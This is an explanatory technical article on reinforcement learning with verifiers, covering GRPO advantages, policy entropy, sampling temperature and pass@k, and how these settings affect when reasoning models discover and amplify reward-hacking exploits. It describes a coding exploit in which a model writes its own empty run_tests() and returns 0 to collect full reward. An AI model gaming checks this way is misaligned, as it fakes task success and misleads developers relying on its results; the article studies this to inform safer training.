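# Entropy, sampling temperature and exploration bonuses as controls on when reasoning models find exploits in reinforcement learning

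## How reinforcement learning with a verifier samples and rewards answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program called the verifier scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the verifier might extract the final number and compare it with an answer key. For code, it runs the submission against a set of tests. In some setups the verifier is also a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that this method is used to train most open models that reason at length before answering.

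Reinforcement learning with a verifier tends to make a model's answers more and more alike, until it rarely tries anything new. Developers counter this by raising the randomness of sampling, rewarding uncertainty or novelty, or loosening the limit on how fast an unlikely choice can gain probability. These measures could also make reward hacking more likely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) attributes reward hacking to the use of proxies, such as passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. A model can learn an unwanted strategy that scores well on the proxy, and it has more chances to find one if it tries more kinds of answer. Whether the measures do increase reward hacking depends on how training samples and rewards answers.

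### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy.

In each training step, the model writes a group of complete answers, or rollouts, for every prompt in a batch. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the rollouts usually differ. The verifier scores each rollout, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for the same prompt. It then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable in the places where they occurred, and tokens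 from rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. The next step samples from the updated model.

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of rollouts sampled for the same question. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts for each question and made a single update after each round of sampling. It still scored answers with a learned reward model, which later work on mathematics and code replaced with a verifier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs enough rollouts per question because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares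 with the other rollouts in its group.

Two parts of the objective restrain the update. A clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. Some later versions omit the penalty, including the one that *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from.

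### The advantage formula

For rollout i, with reward r_i, GRPO computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a group of 16 rollouts where 4 pass, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing rollout gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

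Each token in a rollout receives the advantage computed for the whole rollout. A passing answer might contain a false start, a digression and then the decisive step, and every token in it gets an advantage of +1.73. GRPO can locate the part that led to the reward only by averaging over many rollouts in which the useful parts recur and the useless ones vary.

The size of the push depends on how unusual the result was. If a share s of the group passes, a pass is worth √((1 − s)/s) and a fail −√(s/(1 − s)). For a group of 16 that gives:

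| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | no fails |

A lone success thus gets more than twice the advantage of a success that is one of four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this among the algorithm's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that Gupta and Joshi describe, omits the division. The advantage is then +0.94 for a lone pass and +0.75 for one of four passes, a much smaller difference.

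In the first and last rows of the table, all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 pass, so each reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which would otherwise be zero as well.) The rewards then give the update no direction, whether the problem is far beyond the model or one it has mastered. According to Gupta and Joshi, such groups are common even with a correct verifier. DAPO, another variant, filters them out. A rare behaviour, good or bad, can therefore gain from its reward only if some rollout contains it and another rollout in the same group scores differently.

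### Entropy, temperature and pass@k

Three quantities describe how varied the rollouts are and what the variety is worth.

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. At one position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is that token's probability. Wang and colleagues average this over the positions in a rollout and then over rollouts and prompts. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and when one token is certain it is zero. A model whose entropy has fallen close to zero writes nearly the same answer every time, and its groups drift towards the uninformative rows of the table.

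Sampling temperature acts on the draw. The sampler divides each logit by a number T before converting the logits into probabilities:

p_T(v) = exp(l_v / T) / Σ exp(l_u / T)

Here l_v is the logit of token v, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unscaled probabilities. For the pair at 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the likelier token. Dividing the logits by 2 takes the square root of the odds, so at T = 2 they are 3 to 1 and the unlikely token's chance rises from 10% to 25%. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and its chance drops to 1.2%. Changing the temperature does not itself change the weights, and it affects what the model learns only through the rollouts that the verifier scores.

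The third quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes. If a single answer passes with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out for a problem whose p is known. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had single-sample pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 16 samples the formula gives 95% for the middle problem and only 8% for the hardest. Turned round, the second number means that 92% of 16-rollout groups on the hardest problem would contain no pass, and so would teach the model nothing about solving it. A hundred samples raise the chance of at least one pass to 39%.

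In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula biases the result. If one of four answers passes, the formula gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. Counting pairs directly gives 50%, because three of the six possible pairs include the answer that passed. Chen and colleagues use this second method, which has become the usual one.

The best sampling temperature for pass@k depends on k. In the same 2021 paper, a model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred. Higher temperatures helped with more attempts because they produced more diverse answers, and pass@k counts only the best one. That model is tiny by current standards, but the same reasoning applies to training, where a group of rollouts is in effect a set of k attempts.

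In pass@k, an answer passes whenever the verifier rewards it, so the formula also counts answers that earned the reward without solving the problem.

### An exploit in a coding task

An exploit is a behaviour that earns the verifier's reward without doing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies the timing of such reward hacking in a training environment of 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. One problem gives the model three integers and asks for the largest number it can form by joining their binary representations in some order. For 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 30, because joining 11, 1 and 10 gives 11110, which is 30 in binary.

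The prompt also names the function the grader will call to evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but doesn't show its code. A rollout that solves the task as intended ignores this detail and writes code that tries the six possible orders. But the model can also write its own run_tests(). Because of a loophole in the environment, a second check runs the model's version, and passing that check earns as much reward as passing the real tests. A rollout can therefore get the full reward by returning 0 for every input and defining a run_tests() that tests nothing.

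Deng and colleagues give 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either check. Suppose that all 16 rollouts in a group compile, three solve the problem, one uses the loophole and twelve fail. Four rollouts then score 3.5 and twelve score 0.5. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30, so the advantages are +1.73 for the four and −0.58 for the twelve. The rollout that used the loophole gets the same advantage as the three that solved the problem. The advantage formula uses only the rewards, so the update can't distinguish between them. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

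The result is worse on a harder problem where no rollout finds an honest solution and one uses the loophole. That rollout gets +3.87 and is the only one in the group that training reinforces.

Only some verifier errors can be exploited. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which do not depend on what the answer contains, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of it. If a faulty checker passed one in ten wrong answers at random, those answers would have nothing in common for training to reinforce. A hand-written run_tests() exploits a systematic error, because the same few lines earn the reward each time. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as on the verifier.

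What counts as an exploit is partly a matter of convention, so hacking rates from different experiments are comparable only where the counting rules agree. Deng and colleagues also count a rollout as a hack if its code is correct but it comes with a run_tests() weaker than the real tests, because they take this to show an intent to hack. Their rule is narrower in a second environment, where the loophole check runs only the examples printed in the prompt. A hack there must pass every printed example and fail all the other tests. A partly correct algorithm that happens to fit the examples earns the same reward but does not count as a hack.

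### Discovery, amplification and hacking onset

An exploit develops in two stages during training. Discovery is the first time the model samples an exploit that the verifier rewards, and amplification is the growth in the exploit's probability after that. Hacking onset is the first training step at which exploits make up a specified share of the rollouts, which Deng and colleagues set at half.

How soon a model finds an exploit in training depends mainly on the number of rollouts and the base rate, which is the probability that a rollout from the untrained model contains the exploit. With 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, each step draws 256 rollouts. If the base rate is one in a thousand on every prompt, the pass@k formula gives a 23% chance of at least one exploit per step and an average wait of four to five steps. Doubling the base rate would shorten that wait by about two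 steps. If the base rate is one in a million, the average wait is about 3,900 steps, which is longer than many training runs, and doubling the rate would shorten it by nearly 2,000 steps. These estimates treat the base rate as fixed while the model trains. They suggest that extra exploration makes little difference to when a fairly common exploit first appears, but a large difference for a very rare one.

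Discovery does not guarantee amplification. If the other 15 rollouts in the group all pass honestly, the exploit has an advantage of zero, so its reward does not make it more likely. Even after amplification begins, onset can come much later. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a one-billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest while secretly rewarding the use of a particular word. In one run the word was "Tuesday", which appeared in 0.16% of stories before training. At 128 stories per step, the chance of its appearing at least once in the first ten steps was about 87%, if the base rate held steady. Yet at step 100 the word was in 47.7% of stories, still short of half. Discovery very probably took a small part of that run and amplification nearly all the rest. These proportions may not hold for a loophole in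 a test suite, because the word was a planted stand-in for an exploit and was very easy to produce.

The settings that preserve exploration could affect either stage. A higher temperature changes which rollouts the model samples, so it directly affects discovery. A looser clipping limit lets an unlikely token gain probability faster once it has been rewarded, which affects amplification. Entropy terms and novelty bonuses may affect both. But the same settings also give the model more chances to find honest solutions, which reduce an exploit's advantage when they appear in the same group. In the example above, three honest passes reduced it from +3.87 to +1.73. We cannot tell from the formulas alone which effect is larger, or whether these settings make discovery, amplification or hacking onset happen earlier, and if so, by how much.

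## Why policy entropy falls during training

Policy entropy usually falls fastest at the start of a run. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models for 2,400 updates each, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 updates and 94% in the first 800. Scores on held-out problems rose on nearly the same schedule, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 updates. This pattern comes from the way the update treats likely and unlikely answers that earn the same reward, so it can occur even when the verifier is not faulty.

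### The covariance formula

Cui and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified model, the tabular softmax policy. This policy has a separate logit for every action in every context, so an update can change one logit without changing the others. An action can be a single token or a whole answer. Part of the proof adapts earlier work by Liu.

Let p_a be the probability of action a and H the entropy over all actions, and raise the logit z_a of one action slightly. That action becomes more probable, all the others become less probable, and entropy changes at the rate

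∂H/∂z_a = −p_a (log p_a + H)

By definition the average log-probability is −H, so the bracket is positive for any action whose log-probability is above average. Raising the logit of such an action lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a rarer one increases it. If every logit changes by a small amount Δz_a, the effects add up to

ΔH ≈ −Σ p_a (log p_a + H) Δz_a = −Cov(log p_a, Δz_a)

where the covariance weights each action by its probability. Entropy falls if the logits that rise most belong to actions that were already likely.

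It remains to find Δz_a. With learning rate η, a policy-gradient update changes each logit on average by

Δz_a = η p_a A_a

where A_a is the advantage of action a and the advantages average to zero. The factor p_a appears because training can only learn from answers it has sampled. It draws a likely action more often, and so pushes that action's logit more often. Substituting this into the line above gives the result:

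ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p_a, p_a A_a)

The covariance is positive when the verifier rewards the answers that the model is already likely to give. This is usually the case for a pretrained model on problems it can solve. Each update then makes those answers more likely, and the next group of rollouts contains even more of them.

### Two correct methods with the same reward

Suppose that a model solves a problem by a familiar correct method with probability 0.60, by a rare correct method with probability 0.05, and gets it wrong with probability 0.35. Treat each of these as a single action. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.65 and the advantages are +0.35 and −0.65. (GRPO would also divide them by the standard deviation, about 0.48, which enlarges all the changes by the same factor.) With a learning rate of 1, one average update does the following:

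| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar correct method | 0.600 | +0.35 | +0.2100 | 0.692 |
| Rare correct method | 0.050 | +0.35 | +0.0175 | 0.048 |
| Wrong answer | 0.350 | −0.65 | −0.2275 | 0.261 |

The two correct methods earn the same reward and have the same advantage, but the familiar method's logit rises twelve times as fast because the model samples and reinforces it twelve times as often. In a group of 16 rollouts, the familiar method appears about ten times on average and the rare one less than once.

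The rare method loses a little probability even though the verifier rewarded it every time. Probabilities depend on relative logits, and the rare method's logit rose by less than the average of 0.047. An exploit that appeared in 5% of rollouts and earned the same reward as a common honest solution would lose probability in the same way.

Entropy falls from 0.824 to 0.750 in this update, a drop of 0.074. The formula predicts a drop of 0.056, which is too small because the formula is a first-order approximation and a learning rate of 1 is a large step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted drop is 0.0056 and the actual drop is 0.0058.

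Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, and its formula doesn't include the factor p_a. Both correct logits therefore rise by 0.35, and the familiar method stays exactly twelve times as likely as the rare one. Entropy still falls because wrong answers lose probability, so part of any fall in entropy may come from the model making fewer mistakes.

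The covariance can also be negative when actions with a high advantage have a low probability, and the update then raises entropy (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*). A lone success in a group of 16 is such a case, whether it is an honest solution to a hard problem or an exploit.

In a real language model, all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update on one token also changes the logits of others. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the exact change in entropy as intractable for large models and uses the same tabular assumption instead. The formula still did well when Cui and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, treating whole answers as actions and computing the covariance within each group. The covariance stayed positive throughout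 the run, and its curve closely resembled that of the step-by-step drop in entropy. It was also larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, which would be expected if the model's most probable answers are less reliable on hard problems.

Cui and colleagues take the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is most confident where it is most often right. This calibration may not last. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the more severely entropy collapses, the worse calibrated the model is.

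### The relation between entropy and score

Since scores rise while entropy falls, Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and training set. One can read exp(H) as the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among, which is 2 for an even choice between two tokens and 1 when a single token is certain. The score rises linearly as this number falls towards 1.

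The evidence covers 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and coding tasks. All are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A curve with two constants fit more than 200 data points, and three training algorithms gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B. For the Qwen2.5 family, constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

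At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1 and the score is b − a. Cui and colleagues interpret this as the highest score a run can reach, which it approaches as its entropy falls to zero. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the score is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.3 and 50% at zero.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) still presents the equation as a predictable relationship. The equation has described GRPO runs without countermeasures reasonably well, but it has not held up as a general law. Cui and colleagues noted that entropy behaved differently in work with other models, or with training data the model had not generated itself. They also found no relation between score and the level at which their two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, held entropy.

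Later experiments separated entropy from score more clearly. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) held a seven-billion-parameter model's entropy near 0.3 for most of a 5,000-step run. According to the equation, constant entropy should mean a constant score, yet accuracy on competition problems kept rising to the end. In the comparison run without this control, entropy approached zero and accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 steps. This plateau fits the idea of a ceiling, but the ceiling evidently comes from the training method rather than the model.

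A score can also rise without much loss of entropy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which randomly change the weights and move the model towards the changes that scored well. As a small Qwen model trained on grade-school mathematics, its token entropy on separate science questions dropped substantially under GRPO but stayed largely stable under evolution strategies. Both methods improved single-answer accuracy on average, though GRPO improved it more.

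Higher entropy doesn't reliably mean a better model. In runs with a three-billion-parameter model, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that higher average entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance, given how much earlier findings conflict. The fitted curve can't settle this, because entropy and performance both change during an ordinary run. A developer who raises entropy therefore can't use the curve to predict how the score will change. The curve also doesn't include anything about exploits.

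### Which tokens lose entropy

Tokens contribute very unequally to the fall in entropy. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%, nearly 2,000 times as high.

Luo and colleagues work out what happens to entropy at one position when training samples a token with probability p. If the rollout's advantage is A, entropy changes at the rate

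dH/dη = −A Φ(p), with Φ(p) = p (log p + H) − Σ p_v² (log p_v + H)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. They call Φ the entropy sensitivity. It is positive for tokens above a certain probability and negative for tokens below it, so there are four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout scored above its group's average | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
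| Rollout scored below its group's average | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In the example with two correct methods, reinforcing an answer lowers entropy if its probability is above about 0.51 and raises it otherwise. Each sample of the familiar method lowers entropy by 0.038 per unit of learning rate, while each sample of the rare method raises it by 0.066. But the familiar method appears twelve times as often, so its total effect is about seven times as large. Wrong answers have a probability of 0.35, which is below the threshold, so entropy falls by 0.103 each time training pushes one down. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the three effects add up to −0.056, which matches the result from the covariance formula.

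Luo and colleagues conclude that the likely tokens in successful rollouts cause much of the collapse because there are so many of them. As entropy falls, the model also samples fewer of the unlikely tokens whose reinforcement would raise it again, which makes it easier for the next update to lower entropy further.

A small change to how tokens are weighted can reverse the fall in entropy. Φ averages to zero over the tokens a model samples, so if a token's sensitivity were unrelated to whether its rollout succeeded, the pushes up and down would cancel. Entropy collapses because they don't quite cancel, which leaves a small net push down. STARE, the training method that Luo and colleagues built on this result, takes the least likely 10% of tokens in above-average rollouts and multiplies their advantage by 1.1 whenever average entropy is below 0.3. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way scored 44.2%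 on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 37.1% in the comparison run. Runs with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also had stable entropy and higher scores. Without the 0.3 limit, a factor of 1.05 was enough to make entropy grow steadily, and a factor of 2 made it diverge.

The words that STARE selected on a 32-billion-parameter model included "but", "instead" and "verification", which often appear where a solution changes course. STARE strengthens any unlikely token in a rollout that the verifier rewarded, regardless of what the word is or whether the change of course is a good one. If the rollout succeeded through an exploit, that would include the unlikely tokens that began the exploit.

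### Which tokens should keep it

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, observe that entropy is unnecessary at most positions in a long solution. Uncertainty about the next digit of a sum only causes errors, while uncertainty about how to continue after "Therefore" may lead to a different solution. Their method weights each position by how evenly the model spreads its probability over the plausible next tokens and how close the top two are in probability. The entropy bonus applies mainly to positions with high weights, and a further penalty applies if entropy at those positions falls below a set fraction of its level at the start of training. In an example solution, words such as "Therefore", "Since", "Let" and "implies" received high weights.

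Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. They took the most common of 8 to 32 sampled answers to each problem as the model's final answer. Average accuracy was 35.5% with plain GRPO, 37.0% with an entropy bonus applied equally to all tokens, and 41.6% with PAEC. With the penalty but without the position weights, it was 38.3%.

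These results suggest that where entropy occurs in a solution matters as well as how much there is, but the evidence is weak. Three of the benchmarks are AIME contests with 30 problems each, and nine additional correct answers on them account for almost all of the gain over GRPO. Average accuracy on single answers rose only from 30.3% to 32.7%. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their weights are a proxy and that they did not measure whether a highly weighted position changes the rest of the solution.

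Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, give a reason to doubt such proxies. At each position, they split the model's uncertainty into three choices: whether to write a connective or formatting token at all, which one to write, and what to write if the next token is content. If s is the total probability of connectives and formatting, the entropy is

H = H_b(s) + s H_S + (1 − s) H_C

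where H_b(s) is the entropy of the first choice, H_S that of the choice among connectives and formatting tokens, and H_C that of the choice of content. A position can thus have high entropy because the model hesitates between "So" and "Thus" when the next calculation is already settled. On models with extra mathematics training or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy.

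The choice of connective, such as "Wait" or "Therefore", can change what a model writes next. On a distilled reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that this choice carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token, more than the 0.69 nats a single yes-or-no choice can carry. When a model is uncertain which connective to use, whether the options lead to different continuations has to be checked case by case, and neither STARE nor PAEC does this.

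### Token entropy and variety of strategies

Developers usually log token entropy averaged over all positions, which is only loosely related to how many different approaches a model tries. Suppose a model chooses evenly between an algebraic and a geometric solution, and a single token decides which. This choice adds 0.69 nats to the entropy at that position, but only 0.0007 to the average over a 1,000-token solution. If training removed one of the two methods, the logged average would barely change. Ten even choices between "so" and "thus" would add ten times as much to the average and produce 1,024 wordings of each method.

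The average can also fall while the variety of methods stays the same. In the earlier example with two correct methods, most of the initial entropy of 0.82 was uncertainty about whether the answer would be right. If training removed all the wrong answers and left the two methods in their 12-to-1 ratio, entropy would drop to 0.27.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that token entropy collapsed while a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model was being trained, because most tokens carry out routine steps and became nearly certain. Semantic entropy, which measures the variety of reasoning strategies, stayed high and predicted validation accuracy better than token entropy did. Someone who looked only at token entropy would have wrongly concluded that exploration had stopped.

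Final answers can vary widely even when token entropy is low, because small uncertainties add up over a long solution. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) measured token entropy and final-answer entropy for a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. On one mathematics benchmark, the model had lower average token entropy than on another (0.065 against 0.087) but three times the final-answer entropy (4.88 against 1.64).

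Measuring the entropy of whole solutions instead doesn't solve the problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that invalid solutions vastly outnumber valid ones, so high entropy may only mean that the model produces many different invalid solutions. Exploring wherever token entropy is highest isn't enough either. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compared rules for choosing where to branch new attempts from a partial solution. Branching at the most uncertain tokens gave the greatest variety immediately after the branch, but the solutions differed little in overall structure and few of them passed. Branching according to the entropy of whole sentences gave the highest pass rate with little loss of variety.

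Token entropy still carries some information about exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy tends to be higher where a model checks or corrects itself, and in rare solutions. But these are correlations, and they concern particular positions and answers, not average entropy over a whole run.

Average entropy is an especially poor guide to when a model will find an exploit. Suppose one token decides whether a rollout uses an exploit, and the model chooses the exploit one time in a thousand. This adds about 0.008 to the entropy at that position and 0.000008 to the average over a 1,000-token answer. Average entropy could halve or double while the chance of sampling the exploit stayed the same. A setting that raises average entropy will help the model find the exploit sooner only if it adds randomness at the few tokens where the exploit begins.

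## How training changes what repeated sampling can find

Reinforcement learning makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but it can also make the model less likely to solve a hard problem at least once in hundreds of attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They compare the trained model with its base model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning. In many experiments the base model scores higher once k is large enough. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model has lost an ability in these cases, partly because lucky guesses also raise pass@k when k is large.

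### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Counting pairs, as in the earlier pass@2 example, extends to any k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 answers pass, there are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 56 contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

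When only one of n answers passes, the pass@k estimate is k/n. One pass in 1,024 answers therefore gives a pass@128 of 12.5% and a pass@1,024 of 100%. Published curves often end at k = n, where the score is the share of problems with at least one pass.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Pass@k at large k is often called coverage. Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.02, and that training changes these to 0.90 and 0.001. The average scores on the two problems are then:

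| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | over 99% | 61% |

The trained model is ahead with up to six attempts and behind from seven on. Extra attempts hardly help it because it nearly always solves A on the first attempt and almost never solves B.

Training can make B harder for the model to solve even though the verifier never penalizes a correct answer to it. In 72% of groups of 16 rollouts, the base model fails B every time, so the rewards in those groups provide no training signal for B. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing weights the model also uses to solve B.

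### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024. The trained models were better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

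They also followed one GRPO run on a seven-billion-parameter model, testing it on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and half of the loss in coverage came in the last 150. Stopping this run early would have kept most of the accuracy gain with little loss of coverage.

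On the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. From this and similar comparisons, Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ones.

Low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Increasing the group size in training from 8 to 32 rollouts improved pass@128, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a small KL penalty barely changed pass@1 but greatly reduced pass@128.

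### Whether longer training expands coverage

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued for the opposite conclusion in 2025, when they introduced ProRL, a method for long training runs. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, they argued that most experiments stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to develop new ways of reasoning. ProRL combines GRPO with looser clipping, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model.

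Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with their base model, using up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of ProRL's developers are among the co-authors. They found some expansion in what the models could solve, with one ProRL model staying ahead of the base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. Overall, though, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, only 9 of them in mathematics, and failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved.

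Many of ProRL's gains were in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, its accuracy on one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL had higher average token entropy than its base model (0.52 against 0.44) but lower entropy in its final answers (0.66 against 1.30).

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* tries to reconcile the two positions by dividing training into two stages. It considers a model with a familiar method that earns a good reward, a rare method that earns a better one, and a wrong answer that earns nothing. Early in training, the model mostly samples the familiar method and the wrong answer, so the familiar method becomes more likely and coverage may shrink. Once the familiar method dominates, its reward is no longer above average. The rare method still scores above average whenever the model samples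 it, so probability now shifts from the familiar method to the rare one.

The covariance formula's rule for logit changes, Δz = η p A, shows how this works. Suppose the familiar method, the rare method and the wrong answer have average rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. With a learning rate of 1, the familiar method's logit rises by 0.195 and the rare method's by only 0.006. If the probabilities later become 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001, the familiar method's logit falls by 0.001 and the rare method's rises by 0.002.

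The rare method recovers only if the model keeps sampling it through the first stage, when its probability can fall too low for it to be sampled. Its average reward must also be higher than the familiar method's. If both methods always pass a verifier that only scores 0 or 1, they have the same advantage, so training does not favor the rare one.

Evidence for the second stage is limited. Wu and colleagues followed a 300-step run in which pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% in the middle of the run and ended at 66.7%, so a small expansion came before the shrinkage. 300 steps may be too few to reach the second stage.

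*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* compares update rules rather than lengths of training. One variant of GRPO updated only on below-average rollouts, which lowers the probability of failures without directly raising that of successes. On the 2025 AIME, it reached a pass@256 of 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for both ordinary GRPO and the base model, a difference of six problems out of 30. This suggests that reinforcing successful rollouts causes some of the narrowing, but it doesn't show that ordinary GRPO would recover if it ran longer.

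### Evolution strategies and GRPO

If the narrowing comes from how GRPO updates the model, another method could avoid it while using the same verifier. Two comparisons from August 2026 tested this with evolution strategies, which train a model using random changes to its weights.

Ba and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with the same amount of computation for each method, and tested each model on six tasks. GRPO fell below the base model at both k = 16 and k = 32 in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The averages at k = 32 were:

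| Model | Base model | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

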